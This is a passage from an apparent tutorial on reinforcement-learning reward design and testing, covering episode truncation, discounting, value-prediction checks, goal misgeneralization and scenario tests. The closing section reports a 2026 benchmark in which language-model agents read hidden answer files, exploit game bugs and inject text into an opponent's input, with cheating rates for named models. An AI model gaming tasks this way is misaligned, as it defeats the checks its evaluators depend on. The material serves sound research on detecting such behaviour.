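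The two remedies lead to different behaviour, so the designer has to decide which kind of limit the task has. On Hopper, an agent that could see the remaining time learned to leap forward just before the limit, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". The leap maximised the distance travelled, but the agent would have fallen if the simulation had continued. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps.

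An agent that sees a deadline can also learn to take more risks as the deadline approaches. In another of their examples, a car is in a queue, nine places from its exit. Staying in the queue has a 50 percent chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80 percent chance of doing so, but a 10 percent chance of causing a collision. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit, and a collision ends the episode without a penalty.

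With unlimited time, a car that stays in the queue will eventually arrive, while one that overtakes at every step crashes about two times in three. With nine steps left, staying in the queue succeeds 0.2 percent of the time and overtaking 13 percent, so the reward favours overtaking. A designer who lets an agent observe the remaining time should check which behaviour the reward favours shortly before the deadline.

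Pardo and colleagues tested a standard algorithm, PPO, on 19 simulated control tasks. Adding the remaining time to the agent's input significantly improved performance and stability, especially without discounting, where the version without this input often failed badly. In some tasks, the two versions performed equally well at first, but the one without the remaining time later stopped improving. Better agents survive longer and reach the time limit more often, so this error can get worse as training succeeds.

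They also explain why many agents do well without either remedy. The limit may be so long that the agent rarely reaches it, the observations may contain other clues to the time, or the discount factor may be low enough to hide the confusion. Partial-episode bootstrapping relies on the agent's prediction for the last state, so any error in that prediction spreads to earlier states.

### How software records the difference

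Older versions of Gym, a standard interface between agents and environments, gave the learning code a single flag, *done*, when an episode stopped. The reason for stopping was in a separate record that many programs ignored. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that in July 2022, only one of the top four Google results for tutorials on DQN, a common algorithm, correctly handled episodes that were cut off.

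Gym 0.26 and its successor, Gymnasium, replaced *done* with two flags, *terminated* and *truncated*. The developers rejected designs that would have let old code keep running, because its authors would then have had no reason to fix it. Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits* gives the correct calculation in one line, in which *terminated* is 1 for a true ending and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,(1 - \textit{terminated})\,V(s')$$

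Programmers can still misuse separate flags. Gymnasium's *Gym Migration Guide* offers a simple way to update old code by combining the two flags into *done*. The combined flag works for deciding when to restart the environment, but using it in the target brings back the old error. *Fix termination vs truncation mixup* (sash-a, 2023) reported a high-priority bug of this type in a library whose code stopped counting future value at every cut-off.

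Other libraries record the same distinction differently. TensorFlow's *tf_agents.trajectories.truncation* marks the step where an episode is cut off as the last step but keeps a default discount of 1, so the value of what would have followed still counts. In the robot-simulation library mjlab, the designer names every ending and can mark it as a time-out. According to mjlab's *Terminations*, the software reports marked endings as truncations and unmarked ones as failures.

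The opposite mistake is to record a real ending as a cut-off. Gymnasium lists a robot going out of bounds as a possible truncation, and a programmer might classify a fall into the corridor's stairwell the same way. The target for falling would then include the predicted value of being in the stairwell. The robot never takes a step from there, so training never corrects that prediction. A neural network might generalize from nearby squares and predict about 9.9. Falling would then have an estimated value of about 4.9, more than waiting.

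The choice also affects potential-based shaping. Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero at a step limit, which is right when the algorithm counts no reward after the limit. If the algorithm instead adds the predicted value of the last state, that state should keep its ordinary potential. That predicted value already has the potential subtracted from it, so setting the potential to zero would bias the target.

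### How discounting reverses a preference

Even when the software records every ending correctly, the discount factor can change which ending has the highest return. Suppose the corridor has a shelf one move from the start, where the robot can leave the parcel for 6 points and end the episode. The dock still pays 10 but is six moves away, so its reward has a weight of γ⁵. Ignoring step costs:

| Discount factor | Shelf | Dock | Higher return |
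|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 5.90 | Shelf |
| 0.99 | 6 | 9.51 | Dock |

The preference switches at a discount factor of about 0.903. A designer who lowers the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 to make training more stable therefore also changes where the robot leaves the parcel.

Discounting can reverse which behavior is preferred even in a task that never ends. Knox gives an example in which an agent chooses between two loops to repeat forever. One gives a reward of 1 on the first step and 0 on the second, and the other gives 0 and then 2. The second loop gives twice as much reward per lap, but the first has the higher discounted return whenever the discount factor is below 0.5.

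To make a discount factor easier to judge, Knox converts it into the time after which a reward has lost 90 percent of its weight:

$$\text{time to 10 percent} = \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln \gamma} \times \text{length of one step}$$

Research on self-driving cars often uses steps of 0.1 seconds. At that step length, a reward's weight falls to a tenth after 2.2 seconds with a discount factor of 0.9, after 23 seconds with 0.99, and after nearly 4 minutes with 0.999. With 0.99, a collision one minute away has only about 0.2 percent of its full weight. If an engineer halves the step to make the steering smoother and leaves the factor at 0.99, the 23 seconds become 11.5. Keeping the time at 23 seconds requires a factor of √0.99, or about 0.995.

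### Does the discount factor belong to the task or the algorithm?

Knox distinguishes two discount factors. One is part of the task and determines how to score a policy. The other is a setting of the learning algorithm. It is never higher than the task's factor and is often lower, because a lower factor makes learning more stable. Knox would leave the task undiscounted whenever its episodes end, because people don't appear to judge outcomes by exponential discounting and because undiscounted returns are easier to interpret. With a reward of −1 per step until the goal, for example, the return is minus the number of steps.

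A discount factor sometimes describes the task itself. Murphy interprets it as a constant chance that the interaction will end, which would fit a robot whose battery has a one-in-ten chance of failing at each step. But in tasks that never end, discounting can leave the agent without a single best policy. Knox, citing 2019 work by Naik and colleagues, describes a case in which the agent's network can represent two imperfect policies but not the ideal one. Which of the two has the higher discounted return depends on where the agent starts.

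If the shelf ranks above the dock under the algorithm's discount factor, describing the task as undiscounted won't change what the agent learns. The designer should therefore rank outcomes using the task's discount factor, then check that the algorithm's discount factor gives the same order.

### Checking the endings and the discount factor

1. List every event that can stop an episode, including step limits, boundary checks and simulator errors.
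2. For each event, write down whether it belongs to the task and what value the learning code gives to whatever follows. Read the line that calculates the target, because the name of a flag doesn't show how the code uses it.
3. Recompute the returns of the ranked trajectories with the training discount factor. If the code estimates value beyond a cut-off, continue those trajectories past it.

For the corridor with a shelf, the first two steps might give this list:

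| Event | Part of the task? | Value of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Parcel at the dock or on the shelf | Yes | Zero |
| Fall into the stairwell | Yes | Zero |
| 100-step limit | No | Predicted value of the robot's current square |
| Simulator error | No | Zero, unless someone changes it |

Designers can easily forget that simulator errors may end an episode. mjlab, for example, has a built-in check that ends an episode when the physics calculation produces invalid numbers. If ordinary steps give negative reward, an agent can learn to break the simulator to avoid further penalties.

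For the third step, suppose the designer ranks the dock first, the shelf second, waiting third and falling last. The reward for each time step is −0.01. The 100-step limit isn't part of the task, so a robot that waits receives this reward forever, and its return is −0.01/(1 − γ).

| Trajectory | Designer's rank | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the dock | 1 | 5.86 | 9.45 | 9.89 |
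| Use the shelf | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Wait | 3 | −0.1 | −1 | −10 |
| Step into the stairwell | 4 | −5.01 | −5.01 | −5.01 |

Only the middle discount factor gives the intended order. At 0.9 the shelf ranks above the dock, and at 0.999 falling ranks above waiting. The order is right for factors between about 0.904 and 0.998, so raising the factor to make the agent more far-sighted can introduce an error in the order as well as fix one.

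A designer who wants to train with a discount factor of 0.999 can raise the fall penalty above 10. Alternatively, the designer could make the 100-step limit a real deadline and include the remaining time in the robot's observations. Even with no discounting, waiting would then incur a total penalty of at most 1 and would again rank above falling.

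## Testing the reward wiring and the agent's value predictions

Even when a reward formula ranks every trajectory correctly, a bug can change the numbers before they reach the agent. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a bug of this kind at OpenAI. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations, and a second model learned to score text from their choices. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2:

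$$R = r - \beta K$$

Here *r* is the score, *K* measures the drift, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The outcome makes sense if the first flip applied to the whole sum, *r* − β*K*. Flipping only the sum gives −*r* + β*K*, which rewards incoherent text. Flipping the penalty inside the sum too gives −(*r* + β*K*) = −*r* − β*K*, which rewards unhappy text and still penalises unnatural text.

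The labellers were instructed to rate sexually explicit continuations very low. Because a bug had flipped the sign of the reward, the model quickly learned to write only explicit text, however innocuous the opening. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed only after it had finished. They suggest copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could stop a training run.

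A designer can catch a flipped sign before training by sending known examples through the code and reading the reward where the learning algorithm receives it. Each term in the reward needs its own test. Testing with one happy and one unhappy sentence would have exposed the flipped score. The penalty is zero before training because the model hasn't changed yet, so testing the penalty's sign requires an altered copy of the model.

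For the corridor robot with *c* = 0.01, the designer can replay the three handwritten trajectories through the training code. The total reward should be 9.94 for delivering, −1 for waiting and −5.01 for falling. If the code gives −9.94, 1 and 5.01, the reward has the wrong sign. A plot of the reward during training might not reveal this error, because the recorded reward would rise as the robot learned to fall down the stairs.

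### Tiny tasks with known answers

Bugs can also occur in the learning code. PyTorch's *Debugging RL*, a checklist for programmers, recommends trying an algorithm on small problems with known best returns. Probe environments reduce this idea to tasks of one or two steps, where the designer knows exactly what the agent should learn. AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*, a guide to a software library, describes five for single agents, and AgileRL's *Probe Environments* lists the correct answers:

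| Probe | Correct answer | What failure points to |
|---|---|---|
| One step, reward always 1 | Value 1 | The value network's loss, the error that training tries to reduce |
| One step, reward −1 or 1 depending on the observation | Values −1 and 1 | The value network's learning |
| Two steps, reward 0 and then 1 | Values 0.99 and 1, with γ = 0.99 | Discounting |
| One observation, two actions with rewards −1 and 1 | Always choose the second action | The policy's loss or updates |
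| Two observations, each with a different correct action | Match the action to the observation | The whole algorithm, its batching or its settings |

The designer runs them in this order and stops at the first failure. Most take about 1,000 learning steps with DQN.

A wrong value can identify the bug. If the value in the first probe climbs towards 100, the code is ignoring the end of the episode, since *V* = 1 + 0.99*V* gives 100. In the discounting probe, a first value near 0 means that the later reward isn't reaching the earlier state, while a first value of 1 means that the code isn't discounting. Because 0.99 is easy to mistake for 1, a copy of the probe with a discount factor of 0.5 would be clearer.

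All five probes end by termination, so they can't detect code that treats a cut-off as a termination. A designer can add a probe with one state, a reward of 1 at every step, a cut-off after 10 steps that the agent can't predict, and γ = 0.9. The correct value is 10, but code with this bug settles near 5.3. The probes also supply their own rewards, so they would miss a sign error in the reward code for the real task.

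*DERAIL* (2020) applies the same approach to algorithms that learn rewards or imitate experts. In one pair of tasks, the agent can move between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. Each step gives a reward of 1 in the first version and −1 in the second, so the agent should keep going in the first version and end the episode early in the second. An imitation algorithm with the survival bias that Kostrikov and colleagues found would fail the second version.

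### Probes for language-model agents

AgileRL also has four probes for language-model agents, again in order of difficulty:

1. The prompt never changes, and the model has to produce a fixed digit. This tests whether text generation, reward and training are connected at all.
2. The prompt is a digit from 1 to 3, and the correct answers are 2, 3 and 1 respectively. The model can't succeed without using the prompt.
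3. The prompt is two digits, and the answer is the remainder after dividing their sum by 3, plus 1. For 2 and 3, the answer is 3.
4. The model moves along a row of squares to a target. It receives the target's position only at the start, so it has to use information from earlier turns.

In AgileRL's *LLM Probe Environments*, the last task has four squares, a limit of five turns and a penalty of 0.1 per step. Moving three squares to the target returns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because the final move has no penalty. Staying put until the turns run out returns −1.4.

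The first three probes give full reward if the correct digit appears anywhere in the output, so a model that always writes "123" gets a perfect score. Some of AgileRL's test scripts also measure exact matches, which would reveal this. A designer should check the exact-match score before concluding that a model has passed.

### Comparing predicted and realised returns

Once the agent works on the probes, the designer can test its predictions on the real task. (Some algorithms learn no value function, so there is nothing to compare.)

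1. Freeze the agent and record many rollouts, saving the predicted value of each state and the reward that followed.
2. Work backwards from the end of each rollout to get the realised return from each state: *G* = *r* + γ*G′*, where *G′* is the return from the next state. Use the training discount factor and the rewards the learner receives, after any clipping.
3. Average the gap between prediction and return, both overall and for separate groups of states.

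Suppose the corridor robot predicts a return of 9.94 at the start, but its wheels slip and it falls in 5 percent of attempts. The average return is then about 9.19, so the prediction is about 0.75 too high. With only 20 rollouts, chance typically moves the average by 0.73, so the designer couldn't tell whether the gap was real. With 400 rollouts, chance typically moves it by only 0.16.

Grouping states by how the episode turned out can also create false gaps between predicted and actual returns. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that an agent playing a version of Tetris overestimated the returns of short episodes. Some of this overestimation is unavoidable, because an episode that ends early was probably unlucky, so even a correct prediction would look too high. The designer should instead group states by what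 the agent could observe at the time.

In the same paper, agents playing the Atari games Asterix and Asteroids predicted their returns very well for most of the episode but overestimated them near the end. These episodes ran for the full 18,000 frames allowed, so the actual returns may have left out rewards that the agents correctly predicted after the cut-off.

### Reading values on states the designer has ranked

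A designer can also place the agent in states whose ranking by value is known and check whether its predictions follow that ranking. In the corridor, square 5 is right beside the dock, so the agent should predict a higher value there than at the starting square.

Suppose the reward includes the earlier bonus of +1 for each entry to square 1, and the robot can see how much time is left. With 100 steps left and no discounting, the starting square is worth 57 to a robot that exploits the loop fully. Square 5 is worth about 55, because the robot has to walk back to collect the bonus. The predictions therefore rank the starting square above square 5, which is the reverse of what the designer intended.

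A reversal like this has several possible causes, which the designer can separate:

1. Start rollouts from both states. If the realised returns follow the designer's ranking, the predictions are wrong.
2. If the realised returns are reversed too, write the intended behaviour from the state that should have ranked higher, and compute its return.
3. If that return is higher than the agent's, the agent hasn't learned the intended behaviour. If it is lower, the reward favours something else.

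Delivering directly from square 5 returns 9.99, far below 55, so the fault is in the reward.

For agents that learn from images, researchers can sometimes trace a wrong prediction to what the network detected. *Understanding RL Vision* examined an agent trained on CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. Some errors in its value function occurred when the network mistakenly detected a feature that wasn't in the image. These errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so watching it play would not have revealed them.

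### Why taking a maximum inflates predictions

Q-learning tends to overestimate returns because its target includes the highest estimate among the next actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates usually has a positive error.

Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 9 or 11. The higher estimate is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, so it averages 10.5. That is 0.5 too high, even though each estimate is right on average.

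More actions usually make this worse. If *m* actions have equal true values, and their errors are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the average overestimate is

$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

The maximum is too high by an average of 0.33 for two actions, 0.5 for three and 0.82 for ten. The error also spreads, because each inflated prediction becomes part of the target for an earlier state. With three actions and γ = 0.99, repeated updates would inflate the predictions by 0.99 × 0.5 / (1 − 0.99), or about 50, if the random errors never shrank.

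van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained DQN, which combines Q-learning with a neural network, on 49 Atari games. They averaged its predictions during training and compared them with the discounted returns that its best policy actually obtained. DQN overestimated in all 49 games, by varying amounts. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as the overestimates grew.

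The harm comes from uneven errors, which can make a worse action look better. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating its returns.

Double Q-learning reduces the bias by keeping two sets of estimates, one to choose the next action and the other to evaluate it. In the example with two actions, the first set's estimate for the chosen action still tends to be too high. But the second set's error for that action is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the evaluation averages 10.

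Double DQN gets its second set cheaply. DQN already keeps an older copy of its network, with weights θ⁻, to calculate targets. Double DQN chooses the action with the current weights θ and evaluates it with the older ones:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\,Q\big(s', \arg\max_a Q(s',a;\theta);\,\theta^-\big)$$

On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 100, the median score across the 49 games rose from 93.5 with DQN to 114.7 with Double DQN. When episodes started from positions in a human expert's games, the median rose from 47.5 to 88.4. Scores fell in some games, including Centipede, where the score dropped from 63 to 21.

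These results date from 2015, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out that Double DQN is only a partial remedy. The older network is an earlier copy of the current one, so the two share many errors. Just after each copy, they are identical and the algorithm reverts to ordinary Q-learning. A designer using Double DQN should therefore still compare predicted and realised returns.

### How starting values drive exploration

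Predictions that are too high can be useful at the start of training. If an agent predicts more reward than any action can give, it will lower its prediction for each action it tries and move on to others.

Suppose a robot can leave its parcel at a near dock for 6 points or a far dock for 10, and either choice ends the episode. It always chooses the dock with the higher estimate, taking the near one if they tie. After each attempt, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward. After *n* visits to a dock with reward *R*, the estimate is

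$$Q_n = R + 0.9^n\,(Q_0 - R)$$

The starting value *Q*₀ determines what the robot learns:

| Starting value for both docks | Last attempt at the near dock | Dock the robot settles on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never stops | Near |
| 8 | 1st | Far |
| 20 | 43rd | Far |
| 1,000 | 137th | Far |

If the estimates start at 0, the first delivery raises the near dock's estimate to 0.6, and the robot never tries the far one. If they start at 1,000, the robot finds the better dock but wastes many attempts. In a longer task it wastes many more, because it may have to try every action in every state repeatedly.

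Whether a starting value is optimistic depends on the rewards. Zero is too low in the example with two docks, but it is optimistic if every step has a negative reward. Adding a constant to all rewards can therefore switch this exploration on or off without changing the learning code. Before training, the designer should compare the starting predictions with the lowest and highest returns the task allows. Wiewiora proved that, for Q-learning, any shaping potential counts as part of the starting predictions.

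Optimism also makes an agent try harmful actions. The corridor robot would test the stairwell, which does no damage in a simulator but could in a real building. The effect also wears off, as *2.5 Optimistic Initial Values* points out, so optimism is poorly suited to tasks that change. If the far dock became the better choice only after the robot had settled on the near one, the starting values would no longer lead the robot to try the far dock.

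### Two routes past the same cliff

An agent's predictions also depend on what its algorithm assumes about its future actions. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), a standard textbook, illustrates this with a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high. The start and goal are in the bottom corners, with a cliff along the bottom row between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted.

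The shortest route runs along the cliff edge and takes 13 moves. A route one row further from the cliff takes 15. During training, the agent chooses at random in 10 percent of steps and otherwise takes the action it estimates to be best.

From a square on the edge, 10 moves from the goal, an agent that never explores again can expect a return of −10. Q-learning estimates this value because its updates don't account for later exploration.

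SARSA counts the random actions too. With four actions, the agent takes the best one 92.5 percent of the time and each of the others 2.5 percent of the time. Moving up or back gives −12 in total, and stepping off gives −100 and then −13 for starting again. If exploration affects only the next action, the expected return is

$$0.925(-10) + 0.025(-12 - 12 - 113) \approx -12.7$$

The risk of a single random action on this square lowers the expected return by 2.7, more than the 2 extra moves needed to avoid the whole edge would. SARSA therefore learns a longer route away from the cliff, while Q-learning learns the route along the edge. Zhong found the same difference when rerunning the experiment for *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*.

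In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking experiment, Q-learning earned less reward than Sarsa during training because its random actions sometimes took it over the edge. Q-learning's route is better if the designer switches exploration off afterwards, so the choice of algorithm depends on whether the deployed agent will keep exploring.

SARSA's caution reflects the rate of random actions in training. That rate may be unrelated to how often a real robot's wheels slip, so the caution isn't a general safety margin. A designer worried about slipping should include it in the simulator, where both algorithms can learn from it.

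The same difference affects how predicted returns compare with realised returns. Q-learning's prediction of −10 should match rollouts without exploration, but it will look too high if the designer leaves exploration on. SARSA's predictions should match rollouts with the exploration rate used in training.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong reward

The looping corridor robot could pass every probe and predict its return of 57 exactly, so comparing predicted and actual returns would not reveal the problem. Checking the robot's value predictions against the designer's ranking of states can expose the loop, but only if the designer thinks to rank the states it affects.

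Ziegler and colleagues encountered a wrong reward in the same project as the sign error, when they trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, again using labellers' choices. The trained model mostly copied whole sentences, doing so 98 percent of the time for news and 71 percent for Reddit. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84 percent of the news comparisons and 96 percent of the Reddit ones.

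OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labellers preferred copied text to human summaries, which the researchers judged accurate and better at capturing the overall message. The researchers suspected that labellers chose copied text because it is quick to check. A sign test or a probe would not have caught this, because the code passed on the labellers' preferences as intended.

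## Testing the trained agent in chosen scenarios

The copied summaries were easy to notice because GPT-2 produced them so often. A fault that appears only in unusual situations is much harder to find by watching ordinary rollouts, and it may not noticeably change the average return.

Suppose the dock and the stairwell swap places in 1 percent of episodes for the corridor robot that learned to go right instead of going to the dock. With *c* = 0.01, its return is 9.94 in ordinary episodes and −5.06 in swapped ones, for an average of 9.79. A robot that always goes to the dock averages 9.94. The 1.5 percent difference could be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs, yet the robot that goes right falls down the stairs in every swapped episode.

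A scenario test puts the trained agent into the unusual situation on purpose and records whether it does what the designer expects.

### Building a test

1. State the expectation as something observable, such as "The robot goes to the dock, wherever the dock is."
2. Name a rival explanation for the agent's good results so far, such as "The robot goes right."
3. Construct a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. Swapping the dock and the stairwell does this. Moving the dock two squares further right doesn't.
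4. Fix the pass rule before running anything, including a time limit: "Reaches the dock within 20 steps."
5. Run the test many times, varying details that shouldn't matter, such as the starting square.

The number of runs depends on how much failure the designer can accept. If the agent fails with probability *f*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *f* or more with 95 percent confidence, the designer needs

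$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-f)} \approx \frac{3}{f}$$

runs without a failure. The expectation of fewer than one fall in a thousand episodes therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. Thirty clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10 percent.

The designer should also confirm that a competent agent can pass the test, for example by running a hand-written policy. Otherwise, the trained agent may fail because the test is flawed.

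### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on computer-generated levels with a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. This reward was correct, since getting the coin was the whole task. But the coin was always at the far right of the level, beside a wall, so an agent earned the same reward whether it was heading for the coin or for the end of the level.

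The researchers then put the coin in random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged the enemies and ran competently to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. The result was consistent across ten training runs with different random seeds. This is goal misgeneralization, as with the robot that goes right. Unlike an agent that hacks its reward, these agents scored badly on the reward once the coin was moved.

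To separate misgeneralization from incompetence, the researchers counted two outcomes. An agent that died or got stuck had failed in capability, while one that missed the coin and reached the end had misgeneralized. An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so they made the coin invisible to get a baseline for how often this happens. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed it less often than in this baseline, so the coin had some influence on them.

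Moving the coin ruled out "go to the coin" but left two other explanations, "go right" and "go to the wall". A second test separated these by letting the agent pass through the end wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, which supports "go right".

The value function's predictions, however, were highest when the agent was just left of the wall. In a comparison of 950 images, showing the coin made no significant difference to these predictions. A designer who looked only at the predicted values would have found a fault, but would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

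Agents missed the coin far less often when it was placed randomly in just 2 percent of training levels, and more randomisation helped further.

Langosco and colleagues used the same approach in three other tasks:

| Task | In training | In the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 percent of the time (102 trials) |
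| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys, reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In the maze with a line, we can't judge the agent's choice until someone states an expectation, because choosing the yellow gem is correct if the designer meant "yellow things" but not if the designer meant "lines".

The researchers also proposed a formal test for whether a failing agent is pursuing a goal at all. It compares two probabilities for a trajectory τ:

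$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first probability averages over possible goals *R*, and the second over "devices" *d*, policies that don't optimise anything, with η as the prior weight of each. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if its test reward is low and the first probability is larger on average. In a small gridworld, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a probability above 0.999 of being goal-directed. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got lost when its starting point changed. The sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments, so in practice a person judges whether the agent still looks competent.

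### Editing a game to test a claim

To test an agent in a chosen scenario, a designer must be able to change the environment's state. Atari games, a standard benchmark, run in an emulator that exposes only the screen and a block of unlabelled memory. In *TOYBOX*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rewrote some of these games so that a program can stop play, edit the state and let the agent continue.

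They tested three claims about agents that play Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. One agent had trained for 10 million steps and scored 407 on average. The other had trained for 50 million and scored 777 out of a possible 864. Each condition had 30 trials, and in each one the agent had one life and the equivalent of four minutes of play.

The first claim was that an agent can quickly remove any single remaining brick. The median time ranged from 20 steps for some bricks to 400 for others, with no obvious pattern. The longer-trained agent was fast on more bricks but still slow on some.

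The evidence supported the second claim, that an agent can return the ball whatever its starting angle. For every angle at which the ball could reach the bricks, the longer-trained agent cleared the level in at least one of 30 trials. Because one success in 30 was enough to meet the standard, this shows that the agent can clear the level from those angles, but not that it does so reliably. No agent could have scored on horizontal launches, because Breakout has no gravity and the ball bounced between the side walls forever.

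The third claim came from earlier speculation that a strong agent learns to dig a tunnel through the bricks and trap the ball above them, where it scores quickly. Foley and colleagues gave the agents walls with a tunnel that was complete except for one brick, and varied the tunnel's position. An agent that understood tunnels should have aimed at the last brick wherever it was. Instead, the first agent kept sending the ball to the right side of the screen and the second to the centre column. The researchers rejected the claim, even though the second agent averaged 90 percent of the maximum score.

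### Testing what a planning agent predicts

Some agents choose actions by predicting what will happen next, and their predictions give testers much more to check than their actions do. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) adapts CheckList, a method other researchers developed for testing language software. The tester writes a rule that the agent's predictions should rarely or never break, and a program searches the agent's recorded planning for violations.

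The agent played Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players buy buildings that produce troops, and the troops march along two lanes to attack the other side's bases. Before each 30-second wave, the agent looked two waves ahead using a learned model of the game. Lam and colleagues supported three types of rule:

- Static rules test a single predicted state. For example, there can't be troops of a type that no building produces.
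- Transition rules compare a state with the next one. For example, a base's health can never rise.
- Symmetry rules compare a prediction with its mirror image. For example, swapping the two lanes should swap the predictions.

The agent won 80 to 90 percent of its games against a range of opponents. Its developers examined a game it lost, which contained 103,520 predicted transitions. In 26,540 of them, about a quarter, the agent predicted that the health of the enemy's top base would rise by more than 5 points. It also predicted 663 times that an expensive type of troop would appear without a building to produce it, but made this mistake only twice with a cheaper type. The developers suspected that the agent had bought the expensive troops too rarely to learn about them, which suggests adding more games with those troops to its training.

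Lam and colleagues then asked seven graduate students to test the agent. All had taken a course in reinforcement learning, but none had seen the game or the agent before. After a 30-minute tutorial, they used the rest of a two-hour session to write 126 rules:

| Kind of rule | Number | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 98 | A certain error in the agent's reasoning |
| Suspicion | 12 | A probable error, worth investigating |
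| Unsound | 16 | Nothing, because the tester misunderstood the game |

About one rule in eight was wrong, so a tester should check each rule against the environment before blaming the agent. About two thirds of the valid rules were original rather than variations on the examples provided. One tester wrote 41 valid rules, mostly about the limits of a few quantities, while another wrote only 13 but covered 10 of the study's 15 topics. This suggests that several testers will find more than a single tester who works longer.

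The study had no comparison group, and it counted rules without measuring whether the agent improved. A wrong prediction matters only if it changes a decision, and many of the 26,540 violations may not have affected play. The method also can't be used on agents that plan with internal representations people can't read.

### When tests and average reward disagree

When an agent works with people, their behaviour can also create unusual situations. Knott, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), using a version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and serve it for 20 points.

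The researchers first tried pairing their agents with real people, but people's play varied so much that the results would have needed a huge sample. They then wrote a suite of tests in three categories:

| Category | Example | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual state | A finished soup is sitting on the counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| Unusual partner | The agent is blocking its partner's path | Move out of the way |
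| Unusual partner, recognisable only over time | The partner has stopped moving | Take over the partner's tasks |

For each situation, they looked for one or two concrete cases in which the right action would be obvious to a person, and dropped the few situations that had no such case. They made several versions of each case, with objects and players in slightly different places. One or two versions are usually enough to test ordinary software, but a learned agent may pass a test and then fail it when someone moves an irrelevant plate.

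An agent with a planning process designed by people served as a check on the tests themselves. It passed 86 percent of the tests of unusual states and 95 percent of the tests of unusual partners, which showed that those tests could be passed. It also passed 75 percent of the tests in the third category, although it had almost no memory of past moves. A high score in that category is therefore weak evidence that an agent recognises what kind of partner it has.

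None of the agents trained by deep reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent on the suite. Knott and colleagues used the suite to test three ways of making agents more robust, which were a better model of human play, a wider range of human models, and a wider range of starting states, such as states recorded when two people played together. The wider range of starting states raised the test score but lowered the average reward in validation games, so a designer who looked only at the average would have rejected the change.

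Neither number is the right one to use in every case. The average weights each situation by how often it occurs in the validation games, while the test score weights situations by how many tests the designer happened to write for each. The tests deserve more weight if the deployed agent will meet many unusual partners, or if its failures with them would be serious.

### Planting a shortcut that a program can detect

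Designers often expect a language-model agent not to cheat, and must then check whether it did. Human reviewers are slow, and a model acting as judge can be wrong. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by building a known shortcut into the task and automatically recording whether the agent uses it.

Researchers added a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship, and planted four kinds of shortcut. In single-player games, a hidden file contained the answer, or the game's visible source code had a bug that the agent could exploit. In Tower of Hanoi, for example, the bug let the agent put a larger disk on a smaller one. In two-player games, one file revealed the opponent's instructions, and another let the agent insert text into what the opponent read.

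Each model played five sessions of three consecutive games in each environment. The table gives the percentage of sessions in which the model used the shortcut at least once, as published in May 2026.

| Model | Read the answer | Used the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Edited opponent's input | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
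| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 13.8 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
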